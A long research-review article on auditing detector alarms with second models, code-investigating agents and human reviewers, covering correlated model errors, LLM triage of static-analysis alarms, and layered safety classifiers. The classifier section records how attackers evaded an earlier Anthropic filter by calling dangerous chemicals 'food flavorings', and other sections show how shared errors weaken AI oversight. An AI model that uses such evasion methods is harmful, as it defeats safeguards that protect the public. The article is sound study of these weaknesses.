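A two-token answer with token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02 has a perplexity of 10. In an example from the paper, the first model answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. The second model assigns a low probability to "1942", so the perplexity is high and the answer looks doubtful.

If the answer is a single token such as "yes", the formula reduces to 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability the second model gives that token. Ranking a yes-or-no detector's alarms by cross-model perplexity is therefore equivalent to ranking them by the second model's probability of "yes".

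Gorbett and Jana tested seven models with up to 8 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions across many subjects, cross-model perplexity separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.60 for the first model's own entropy. The difference came from errors the first model made confidently. For one pair of models, average cross-model perplexity was about nine times as high when only the first model was wrong as in the other cases, while the first model's entropy barely changed.

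The method failed when both models lacked the same knowledge. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B's answers to trivia questions, the AUC was only 0.42, which is worse than guessing, while Mistral-7B's own entropy reached an AUC of 0.85. The two models were almost equally accurate on these questions. A more accurate second model generally helped on trivia questions that came with a source passage, but made no clear difference on the multiple-choice questions. Gorbett and Jana never used a second model less accurate than the first, so their results do not show whether a weaker model could audit a stronger one.

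Perplexity can also be high for a correct answer in unusual wording. Comparing the two models' final answers avoids part of this problem, but the second model then has to produce its own answer, which takes more computation. These are average AUCs for pairs of models that differed in accuracy by more than five percentage points:

| Questions | Second model judges whether the answer is right | Cross-model perplexity | Comparison of final answers |
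|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Trivia with a source passage | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Trivia without a passage | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| School mathematics | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

Perplexity was almost as good as comparing answers on multiple-choice questions but much worse in mathematics, where a wrong solution can consist mostly of plausible steps. In the first column, the second model judged without reasoning first, and its probability of answering "yes, this is right" was close to useless, at least for models this small. If a detector explains its alarms at length, its owner would probably do better to have the second model examine the case from scratch than to score the explanation.

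### How often different models make the same mistake

All of these methods miss errors that both models make. Two studies from 2025 measured how often language models make the same errors.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both had answered wrongly and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option.

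| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Some pairs of models gave matching answers far more often than their origins suggested. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different developers.

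The number of a detector's false alarms that an auditor will repeat depends on how often both models err on the same case. An owner cannot use the 60% directly to predict this number, because two models that both err on a yes-or-no question always give the same answer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure of similarity that allows for this. It compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

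similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two yes-or-no models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of cases if their errors were independent. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5, and each model shares 55% of its errors with the other. The full similarity measure uses the models' output probabilities instead of only their chosen answers.

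Goel and colleagues used this similarity measure to test language models as judges. Nine judges marked written answers from 39 models as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. Judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because the more similar models were also more accurate, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy.

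One of the judges, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the smaller Qwen model was right less often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% of the time, against 51% for Llama). A judge with this bias would accept too many false alarms from a related detector. Kim and colleagues found a similar bias, and also found that judges underrated models more accurate than themselves. An auditor less accurate than the detector may therefore dismiss true alarms.

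More capable auditors do not necessarily share fewer errors. Goel and colleagues compared more than 100 models with public weights and found that the average similarity between models from different developers rose with their capability. Both studies predate the current generation of models, so new measurements are needed to determine how similar today's strongest models are.

### Errors hidden by agreement

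Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied false agreement, which occurs when two models both accept the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then

false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the product rule for independent errors, and the second is the covariance that shared errors add.

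The study tested 15 models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on five sets of true and false claims. It mainly used probes, which read a model's internal state, and compared them with the models' ordinary yes-or-no outputs. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. In same-family pairs, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims, only slightly more than the 8.9% in cross-family pairs. With another type of probe, this rate was slightly higher across families than within them. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. On average, disagreement between two models exposed only about two fifths of the more accurate model's errors.

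Changing family had little effect partly because the error rates were high. Two models that each accept about 20% of false claims will both accept many of the same ones by chance. Correlation matters more for a detector with a low false positive rate. In the running example, the detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless cases and the auditor 10%. If the auditor's wrong dismissals stay at 45, the formula gives:

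| Error correlation on harmless cases | False alarms left after the audit | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 495 | 63.3% |
| 0.26 | 2,178 | 28.2% |
| 0.36 | 2,825 | 23.2% |

At either measured correlation, the audit loses most of the benefit that independent errors would give. But an auditor with the lower correlation leaves 647 fewer false alarms, so choosing a model from another family could help more here than it did in the study. The correlations were measured on language models judging written claims, and they could be quite different for two haemorrhage detectors or two code scanners.

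Using probes to read a model's internal state instead of its output did not make errors more independent. The correlation between errors was 0.28 for probes and 0.25 for outputs. Probes did reduce false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1% when both methods accepted claims at the same rate, but almost entirely because they were more accurate.

Gorbett and colleagues also devised a way to find some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. They paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72", and asked the models about each separately. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both must share an error. An owner could do the same with "this code contains a security flaw" and "this code contains no security flaw".

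The check gives only a minimum for the models' shared errors. On three sets of claims, typically 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, depending on the set, but contradictions could prove an error rate of only 2% to 11%. When both models accept the false claim in a pair and reject the true one, their answers are consistent, so the check finds no error. A badly worded pair, in which both claims are true or both are false, can produce a contradiction even when the models share no error.

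To find the remaining shared errors, the researchers trained a classifier on the internal states of both models. Among claims that both models had accepted, it separated false from true with an AUC of 0.82. Of the tenth it rated most suspicious, 31% to 48% were false, compared with 5% to 18% of a random selection. But its AUC fell to about 0.64 on kinds of claims that were not in its training data.

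A classifier with access to only the better of the two models did slightly better than one with access to both, and probes trained only to recognise true claims reached an AUC of 0.90 on the same task. Labelled cases may therefore be more useful for training a more accurate auditor than for training a classifier to detect shared errors. All of these classifiers need access to a model's internals, but the owner of a closed detector could still read those of an open auditor.

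### Choosing a model that makes different errors

A sensible first choice for comparison is a model trained on different data from the detector. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, a 2026 conference paper, found that models with overlapping training data or tasks often had more similar internal representations. Fang and colleagues accounted for this when they tested their auditor on a second, open-source haemorrhage detector, retraining the detector on half of the competition scans and the auditor on the other half. Scans from the same collection still share labelling rules and a mix of patients, so data from other hospitals would be a stronger test of independence.

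Architecture and developer also matter, but their effect is limited. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that a shared base architecture raised the rate of identical wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points and a shared developer raised it by 6.6. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points. Models from different developers still gave the same wrong answer far more often than random guessing would produce. In tests by Gorbett and Jana, Qwen-7B was very good at finding errors by OLMo-7B, a model of the same size from another developer, with an AUC of 0.90 on multiple-choice questions. But its failure with Mistral-7B on trivia shows that choosing a model from a different developer doesn't guarantee good error detection.

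Adding models helps little if they share errors. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading language models provided only about two votes' worth of independent information. Before paying for a larger panel, the detector's owner can run a few candidate auditors on alarms that experts have already checked, then count the false alarms each one repeats and the true alarms it rejects. The candidate whose errors correlate least with the detector's may still be a poor choice if it rejects too many true alarms.

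Different evidence can distinguish cases that every model confuses. Five more networks given the same scan may all mistake a calcium deposit for blood, but a follow-up scan can show whether the bright area has changed.

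## Auditors that examine evidence the detector did not use

An investigating auditor collects information the detector didn't have, such as a patient's earlier scan or the rest of a program, and bases its verdict on what it finds. Software suits this kind of audit because the auditor can usually read the whole program and can sometimes run it. When a detector flags a line of code as flawed, the auditor can read the surrounding files, check whether the program could ever take the path described in the alarm, or try to trigger the flaw.

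### One code alarm from report to verdict

Many detectors of code flaws are static analysers, which examine a program without running it. A typical rule follows data from a source, such as text that a website visitor typed, to a sink, such as an instruction that runs a command on the server. If the visitor's text seems able to reach the sink, the analyser raises an alarm. To scan millions of lines quickly, the analyser has to simplify how programs behave, which causes false alarms.

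*Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) describes a program from a public test set that stores a visitor's text in a table under one key and a fixed, harmless value under another. The program then fetches the harmless value and puts it in a command. Two widely used analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep, both raise a false alarm because they track what goes into the table and what comes out, but not which key each value belongs to.

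Another of these programs shows how an audit works. The alarm alleged that a visitor could make the program open files outside its intended folder by putting "../" in a file name. A language model that received the flagged file agreed with high confidence, because text from the visitor's request seemed to become part of the file name. Xiong and Zhang then gave the alarm to an agent, a language model that can issue commands, read the results and choose its next step:

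1. The agent opened the flagged file and traced the file name back to a helper function that appeared to fetch the visitor's text.
2. It opened the helper's own file and found that the function always returns the fixed word "bar", whatever the visitor sends.
3. It read the code that transforms this word, along with the settings file that selects the transformation, and confirmed that neither brings the visitor's text back in.
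4. It checked that the folder is fixed too.
5. It concluded that the program always opens the same file, so the alarm was false.

The fact that settled the question was in a file that the first model had not read.

In other cases the auditor has to test whether the program can follow the path that would cause the problem. In one example, the detector reported that a visitor could alter a database query. The visitor's text would reach the query only if (7 × 18) + 106 were 200 or less. The auditor calculated that the sum is 232, so that branch never runs. Real programs are harder to audit because their conditions depend on variables, and the auditor must judge whether any values could satisfy every condition along the path at once.

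### The Tencent study

In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested auditors on real alarms from Tencent's advertising business. The detector was BkCheck, Tencent's in-house static analyser. A developer reviews every alarm it raises, and a second reviewer rechecks those the developer considers false.

The researchers took 433 alarms from ten months of these reviews, covering the three most common types: using a reference that points to nothing, reading or writing outside the bounds of a block of memory, and dividing by zero. Of these, 328 were false and 105 were real bugs. The researchers left out alarms that reviewers could not resolve or whose surrounding code was unavailable, so the set may be easier than Tencent's daily work. Its share of false alarms is also lower, at 76%, compared with more than 90% when the excluded alarms are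 counted.

They compared several ways of using a language model as the auditor, including these four:

- A plain prompt asks the model whether the alarm is false.
- A prompt with examples also shows it some false alarms and real bugs.
- LLM4SA adds hundreds of lines of related code, such as the functions that call the flagged one and those that it calls.
- LLM4PFA uses program analysis to extract the conditions on the path to the alleged bug. An agent then looks up whatever code it needs to judge whether the program could take that path.

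They tried each method with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and two models with public weights, Qwen-3-Coder and DeepSeek-R1, taking the majority verdict of three runs. Each cell gives the share of false alarms removed, followed by the share of real bugs kept:

| Method | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4 | Qwen-3-Coder | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 45% / 66% | 26% / 83% | 52% / 62% | 29% / 84% |
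| Prompt with examples | 43% / 64% | 72% / 74% | 72% / 59% | 65% / 83% |
| LLM4SA | 84% / 84% | 89% / 72% | 96% / 65% | 92% / 86% |
| LLM4PFA | 98% / 75% | 94% / 88% | 98% / 79% | 95% / 86% |

The plain prompts did little better than chance. GPT-4o kept 66% of the real bugs but also 55% of the false alarms, a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Precision rose from 24% before the audit to 28%. Telling the models to reason step by step did not help much. With LLM4PFA, Claude kept 88% of the real bugs and only 6% of the false alarms, which raised precision to 83%.

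Much of the improvement came from adding related code, since LLM4SA alone raised the share of false alarms GPT-4o removed from 45% to 84%. Analysing the path removed still more false alarms with all four models, but its effect on real bugs was mixed. The share of real bugs kept rose from 72% to 88% with Claude but fell from 84% to 75% with GPT-4o.

LLM4PFA removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms but also wrongly dismissed 12% to 25% of the real bugs. Claude removed about 308 false alarms and dismissed about 13 real bugs. By the rule for dismissing alarms, using Claude is worthwhile only if missing a bug is less than about 24 times as bad as handling a false alarm. GPT-4o removed about 321 false alarms and dismissed about 26 real bugs, so its limit is about 12. If 90% of the alarms were false and Claude's error rates stayed the same, Claude's limit would rise to about 70.

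Du and colleagues note that companies expect such a tool to keep at least 90% of real bugs, and that no version of LLM4PFA did. They therefore suggest using LLM4PFA to replace one of the two rounds of human review.

#### Accuracy from dismissing everything

LineVul, a classifier that other researchers had trained to find vulnerable code, scored 76% accuracy on the same alarms by calling all 433 of them false. It was therefore right about the 328 false alarms and wrong about every real bug. Even the best method that changed only the prompt was less accurate, at 72%.

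Du and colleagues think LineVul behaved this way because most of its training code was harmless. Three other classifiers of this older type were 36% to 44% accurate. The researchers did not retrain any of the four on Tencent's code, so the comparison does not show how well an error predictor trained on the company's own past alarms would do.

#### Time and cost per alarm

Across the methods whose costs the researchers report, an audit took between 2.1 and 109.5 seconds on average and cost between $0.0011 and $0.12. These are the figures for LLM4PFA:

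| Model | Seconds per alarm | Cost per alarm | Real bugs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.6 | $0.020 | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 16.7 | $0.120 | 88% |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 16.1 | $0.0056 | 79% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.3 | $0.0025 | 86% |

At these rates, auditing all 433 alarms would cost about $52 with Claude and $1 with DeepSeek-R1, but Claude would keep about two more real bugs. Even the slowest audit took much less than the 10 to 20 minutes that Tencent's staff spend on an alarm.

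#### What carries over to learned detectors

BkCheck is a rule-based detector, not a learned model. Its false alarms occur where its rules simplify how a program behaves, and a language model that reads more of the code can often fill in what the rules leave out. Du and colleagues also attribute part of the strong result to BkCheck's simplicity, since most of its alarms involve short stretches of code. The alarms that every method misjudged were in functions that were about 96 lines longer than average and had 21 more conditional statements.

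The method of investigation should also work with learned detectors. Whether a program can take a certain path depends on the program, not on the detector, so an auditor can use it to refute an alarm from any source. The removal rate of 94% to 98% may not hold, however. If the detector is itself a language model, it may misread the same code that the auditor misreads. It may also report only that a function looks dangerous, which gives the auditor no specific path to test.

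### What agents add, and what they dismiss

Xiong and Zhang tested three agent frameworks, which are programs that let a language model work with files and tools. OpenHands and SWE-agent let the model search the code over many rounds, while Aider usually finishes in one. The main test used the OWASP Benchmark, a public set of 2,740 small Java programs, of which 1,415 contain a deliberate flaw and 1,325 do not. Four static analysers together raised alarms on 98.3% of the harmless programs. After the audit, these shares still had an alarm:

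| Model | Plain prompt | Aider | OpenHands | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 14.3% | 14.9% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 | 20.4% | 20.3% | 16.3% | 14.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 11.2% | 13.2% | 15.8% | 13.1% |

Claude benefited most from working as an agent, but DeepSeek did slightly worse as an agent than with a plain prompt. Xiong and Zhang examined 145 false alarms that DeepSeek had dismissed when given a plain prompt but kept when it worked through SWE-agent. The agent had often found a different problem, such as an error message that revealed internal details, and counted it as support for the original alarm. An auditor therefore needs to judge the specific flaw that the detector reported, even if it finds other problems that may deserve their own alarms.

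The best combination, Claude with SWE-agent, also dismissed many real flaws. It classified 314 of the 1,411 vulnerable programs (22%) as harmless. It removed only about four false alarms for each real flaw it dismissed, although the ratio would be better in ordinary code, where a smaller share of alarms is real.

The wrong dismissals were concentrated in a few types of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Real flaws dismissed |
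|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting (a visitor can insert code into a web page) | 0.4% |
| SQL injection (a visitor can alter a database query) | 1.1% |
| Command injection (a visitor can run commands on the server) | 2.4% |
| Weak encryption | 77% |
| Weak hashing (an unsafe way to scramble data) | 85% |

An agent can settle an alarm about injection by following the visitor's text through the code. Judging whether an encryption method is too weak requires knowledge of encryption and of what the program needs to protect, and the agent may dismiss such alarms as advice about good practice. An owner could let the agent dismiss injection alarms but send encryption alarms to a person.

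Better prompts might also help. *QASecClaw* (Ameen, Alam and Islam, 2026) used a language model to review Semgrep's alarms on the same benchmark, with prompts that identified the type of flaw. False alarms fell from 560 to 64, while sensitivity fell by 3.1%. Results on weak encryption were nearly perfect. Because the two studies used different models and detectors, the prompts may not be the reason for the difference. QASecClaw also keeps the original alarm if the auditor crashes, times out or returns an unreadable answer, so that no real flaw is dismissed because of a technical fault.

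#### Results on real programs

Small test programs may be easier to audit than real software. Xiong and Zhang therefore sampled 50 CodeQL alarms from real Java projects, and one of them labelled most of these by hand. The three models behaved very differently when working through OpenHands:

| Model | False alarms dismissed | Real flaws dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21 of 31 | 2 of 19 |
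| DeepSeek Chat | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 |

The totals differ because GPT-5 did not complete two of the audits. It removed 93% of the false alarms, the highest rate in this test, but also dismissed two thirds of the real flaws. DeepSeek dismissed no real flaws but left most of the false alarms in place.

A second sample contained 50 alarms from versions of C and C++ projects written after Claude Sonnet 4's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the answers. Claude with SWE-agent dismissed 21 of the 22 false alarms and 1 of the 28 true ones. With a plain prompt, it dismissed only 8 of the false alarms and 1 of the true ones.

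Xiong and Zhang then removed parts of the agent to see which ones mattered. When the agent could not open other files, it dismissed 10 false alarms and often gave no verdict. When it had to answer in a single round, it dismissed 9. The plain prompt still dismissed only 8 when given every file that the full agent had opened. They conclude that the advantage came from searching and reasoning in steps, not from having more text to read.

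This seems to conflict with the Tencent study, where adding code to a single prompt helped a lot. The reason may be that LLM4SA selects code related to the alarm, whereas this prompt contained whole files. The types of alarm also differed. Of the 14 cases that the agent got wrong only when limited to one round, 12 were alarms about variables that the program supposedly never used. The full agent could refute such an alarm by searching for a later use of the variable, so much of its advantage in this sample came from a simple search.

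Searching takes more computation. An audit by Claude through SWE-agent used about 131,000 tokens and cost $0.15 on average, compared with 13,000 tokens and less than $0.05 through Aider.

### Reproducing the finding

Triggering a flaw is stronger evidence than reading about it. Codex Security, a product from OpenAI, applies this to alarms raised by AI. A language model searches a company's code for flaws, and the system then tries to reproduce what the model found. OpenAI's *FAQ* describes the process:

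1. The model summarises what the software does, which inputs it trusts and where an attacker could get in.
2. It scans changes to the code for likely flaws and ranks them.
3. For a likely flaw, the system runs commands or tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment that it deletes afterwards.
4. It records the commands, their output and whether the attempt succeeded. If the flaw reproduces, the system marks the finding as validated.
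5. Where it can, it proposes a fix, which a person has to approve.

If the attempt fails, the finding remains on the list as "unvalidated", and engineers can see in the logs what the system tried. This is sensible because a real flaw may fail to reproduce for many reasons. For example, the program might not build in the sandbox, or the flaw might depend on a service missing there. Validation therefore helps people decide which alarms to check first, but it does not give them grounds to dismiss the rest.

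Reproduction also reduces shared errors. A language model that reviews its own finding by rereading the code may repeat its mistake, but its opinion does not affect whether the program crashes. The model can still choose a bad test, such as one that triggers the flaw only under conditions that never occur in the real system. OpenAI says the product does not replace human checks of whether an attacker could exploit a flaw.

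When it announced the product, OpenAI reported that the false positive rate had fallen by more than 50% across all code scanned during a customer trial. In one case, repeated scans of the same code produced 84% less noise. These figures reflect every improvement made during the trial, so they don't isolate the effect of the sandbox. The announcement also omits how many findings were false to begin with and how many real flaws the changes caused the product to miss. Over 30 days, the product scanned 1.2 million code changes and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity flaws.

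### Safety classifiers that consult a stronger model

AI companies use detectors to stop chatbots from giving people dangerous help. Almost all conversations are harmless, and running a large model on every one would be expensive, so a cheap detector can screen them all and pass the suspicious ones to a stronger model.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's version, which looks for requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe reads the chatbot's internal state as it writes each reply. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier, built from a small Claude model, reads the text of the conversation. The system then combines their scores, which are logits:

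final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In a month-long test on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic for a second look, and the full system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal, or about 1 in 110 of the cases the probe had sent. Because an alarm from the probe leads only to a second look, Anthropic can set the probe's threshold low enough to catch more attacks. The 0.05% figure doesn't show how many of the flagged conversations were harmful, so it doesn't measure precision.

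One layer uses the chatbot's internal state and the other uses the text. On a collection of attempted attacks, their scores were less closely related than those of two classifiers that both read the text, and combining the two layers stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. Gorbett and colleagues did not find that probes made errors more independent when models judged written claims, so the benefit may depend on the task.

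Wider context also helped. An older Anthropic system used one classifier to read the user's request and another to read only the reply. Attackers got around it by having the chatbot refer to dangerous chemicals as "food flavorings", which made the reply look harmless without the request. People Anthropic paid to attack this system found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. When a single classifier read the request and reply together, they found 2 in 226,000, about half the rate, although two cases are too few for a precise estimate.

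That classifier needed 50% more computation than the older system because it used a larger model to check the replies. The version with the probe needed 3.5% as much computation as the older system. Attackers made about 198,000 attempts on that version and found one serious weakness. As with any confirmation policy, the second classifier cannot catch an attack that the probe does not pass on.

Google DeepMind tested a different way of choosing which cases to pass on. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a probe to look for requests for help with cyberattacks. The system accepts the probe's verdict when the score is very low or very high, and sends the cases in between to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. When about 8% of cases went to Gemini, the combination had a lower error rate than the probe or Gemini alone,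 and it cost roughly a fiftieth as much as using Gemini for every case. The uncertainty ranges for the error rates overlap, so the improvement in accuracy is less certain than the saving.

The combination may work because the two layers make different mistakes. Gemini wrongly flagged 14% of short, harmless questions about computer security, compared with 7% for the probe. But when attackers disguised their requests as part of a story, Gemini missed 21% and the probe missed 42%. Like any filter based on confidence, the method can't correct a false alarm with a very high score, because that alarm never reaches Gemini.

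### Do auditors check the evidence?

An investigating auditor often relies on other tools, whose output can be wrong. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, measured how language models respond to such errors in 16,572 audits of C and C++ code. They used 916 pairs of functions, each made up of a version with a known flaw and its fixed version. Eleven model configurations from four companies judged whether functions were vulnerable, usually with notes from a static analyser.

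In some audits, the researchers replaced true notes with false ones. In a false assurance, they told the model that a vulnerable function contained the safety check it lacked, and cited a line number. In a false alarm, they told the model that a repaired function was still missing the check. The model could refute either claim by reading the function.

The two kinds of false note had opposite effects on one model, deepseek-chat. It recognised 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes, but only 64% with false assurances about the same operations. False alarms raised the share of repaired functions that it correctly cleared from 67% to 79%, apparently because the claim that a check was missing led the model to look for the check and find it.

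Liu and Gao then repeated the test on seven new models, after fixing their hypothesis and analysis. False assurances significantly lowered the detection rate for vulnerable functions in four of the seven, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations.

The models' written answers suggest why. Deepseek-chat disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%. It could check both, since it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances when the researchers asked it only to compare each claim with the code. But a model told that a check exists has less reason to search for it than one warned that it is missing. Another model, qwen-plus, disputed false assurances more often than false alarms. False assurances did not mislead it in the first test, though they lowered its detection rate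 by 11 points in a later one.

This partly helps an auditor whose job is to question alarms, since models already tend to investigate them. But if a tool wrongly reports that a program has made a visitor's text safe or that a path cannot run, the auditor may accept the report and dismiss a real flaw. Models can also be too sceptical of alarms. When deepseek-chat checked the analyser's true warnings, it rejected 45% of them. More generally, auditors can adopt the account given by the system they audit.

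True notes raised accuracy by only about two percentage points in the two configurations that Liu and Gao tested with a full set of notes. These notes described only the function that the model was already reading, whereas the Tencent methods, which produced large gains, supplied code from elsewhere in the program that the model could not otherwise have seen.

#### Checking claims in a separate call

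Liu and Gao tried several ways to make models check assurances. The most promising change to the prompt presented each assurance as a claim to verify. On the first set of functions, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 64% to 82%. On new functions, the rate rose only from 38% to 45%, and that increase could have been chance. Printing the line of code that contradicted an assurance did not help, because the models did not use the contradiction.

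Checking the notes in a separate request worked better. The model first compares each note with the code, without judging whether the function is vulnerable. A second request asks for that judgement and shows the model which notes the code supports and which it contradicts. In a test with hypotheses fixed in advance, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 54% to 66% when the notes gave false assurances, without lowering its accuracy when the notes were true. For qwen-plus, the detection rate under false assurances rose from 78% to 84%, which was not statistically significant.

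In earlier trials, showing the contradicted notes worked better than removing them, perhaps because an explicit contradiction draws the model's attention to the missing check. The method doubles the number of requests, but an owner could limit the increase by using it only when the auditor is about to dismiss an alarm and checking only the assurances that support the dismissal.

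## AI auditing compared with human review

Many of the experiments so far judged auditors against labels provided by people, which assumes that a careful person is always right. But people who check a model's alarms also make mistakes, some of them because they have seen the alarm. A fair comparison measures, for both human and AI auditors, the share of false alarms they remove and the share of true alarms they wrongly dismiss.

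### How well people catch false alarms

Breast-screening programmes often have two radiologists read each mammogram. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, replaced the first radiologist with a commercial AI for about half of the readings. Four radiologists acted as second readers of mammograms from 220 women. They saw the marks that the AI or one of five colleagues had made, and could accept or dismiss them or add their own. The ground truth came from tissue tests and two years of follow-up, so the study could also detect the second readers' mistakes.

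These are the results for all 1,760 readings, each of one breast:

| First reader's result | Second reader was right | Second reader was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| True alarm (316) | 303 kept | 13 dismissed |
| False alarm (394) | 193 dismissed | 201 kept |
| Missed cancer (52) | 20 found | 32 missed again |
| Correct negative (998) | 943 left alone | 55 new false alarms |

The second readers kept 96% of the true alarms but also 51% of the false ones. At these rates, reviewers checking the 5,850 alarms in the running example would keep about 863 true alarms and 2,525 false ones. Precision would rise from 15.4% to only about 25%.

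The reviewers corrected some types of the AI's false alarms more often than others. They corrected 63% of those caused by large, harmless calcium deposits (29 of 46), 46% of those caused by tiny deposits (81 of 177) and 21% of those caused by benign masses (9 of 42). The AI had marked all 13 of the cancers they dismissed, which were mostly small masses or subtle differences between the breasts.

Second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first opinion when it came from the AI rather than a person. Sossavi and colleagues conclude that radiologists examine an AI's opinion more critically. Another possible reason is that the AI's false alarms were easier to recognise, since nearly half of them involved calcium deposits. Telling readers whether the first opinion came from an AI or a person seemed to help. They corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew the source and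 in 13.6% when they did not.

This scrutiny did not offset the AI's extra false alarms. When the results are adjusted to a realistic cancer rate of about six in 1,000 women, the workflow with the AI would recall 208 of every 1,000 for more tests, compared with 168 when a radiologist read first.

A study of chest X-rays found that radiologists can also trust AI too much. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) showed six radiologists the same 90 X-rays four times, first without AI and then with results that supposedly came from AI programs. The researchers had made up the results, and 12 of them were wrong. The analysis left out one radiologist who had doubted the cover story.

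| Planted error | Radiologists' error rate without AI | With the wrong AI result |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm (8 healthy patients) | 51.4% | 80.5% to 86.0% |
| Missed cancer (4 patients) | 2.7% | 20.7% to 33.0% |

The ranges cover three ways of presenting the AI result. The eight healthy patients were evidently hard to judge, because even without AI the radiologists wanted an unnecessary follow-up scan about half the time. By the earlier formula for repeated errors, the radiologists' later error rates match what would be expected if they had copied the AI on 60% to 71% of these patients and judged the rest independently. These figures are very uncertain because they come from five radiologists and eight patients.

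The two studies do not necessarily conflict. In the breast study, every second reader saw another opinion first, so the study cannot show how many false alarms these readers would have raised on their own. They had also studied a summary of the AI's common mistakes, whereas the researchers told the chest radiologists only that each program performed well. Knowing how a detector tends to fail may help a reviewer audit its alarms.

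#### Do explanations help?

An owner might expect reviewers to do better if they can see why the detector raised an alarm. SHAP, a widely used explanation method, assigns each input a share of the difference between a case's score and the model's average score. In a fraud detector, for example, it might attribute most of a high score to the size of a payment.

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, tested whether SHAP explanations help people tell true alarms from false ones. In the first experiment, 102 students judged alarms from a model that predicted which people earned more than $50,000 a year. Their accuracy was 59% when they first saw each alarm without an explanation and 61% when they then saw it with one. A statistical test ruled out a difference of five points or more. A second experiment with 57 participants,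 mostly graduate students, also found no significant benefit.

The explanations affected what people considered. For one alarm about a pupil's mathematics grade, 11 of 29 participants who saw an explanation mentioned the pupil's absences, compared with 2 of 20 who saw none. But groups in the first experiment mentioned the model's confidence score more often than any other evidence except the facts of the case. A reviewer who relies mainly on that score is only applying another threshold to it. Experts working in their own field might use explanations better than these students did.

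Human reviewers can miss a problem and still be confident in their review. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong without causing an error message. They often missed the hidden faults while feeling sure of their judgement. Some ran only general checks that could not have revealed the fault, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

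### When AI help hides AI errors

An early experiment on combining human and AI review was encouraging. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI described CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to point out bugs in ChatGPT's code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers working with CriticGPT, who were in effect auditing its alarms, caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

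A much larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), found a serious drawback to AI help. The team, led by Sampura Research and including researchers from Stanford and the UK AI Security Institute, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited online. The 3,957 questions came from eight collections and included whether an agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was lying.

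Three people answered each question, and the most common answer counted as the group's. Groups without help were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. The groups and the model made some of their mistakes on different questions, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78.0%.

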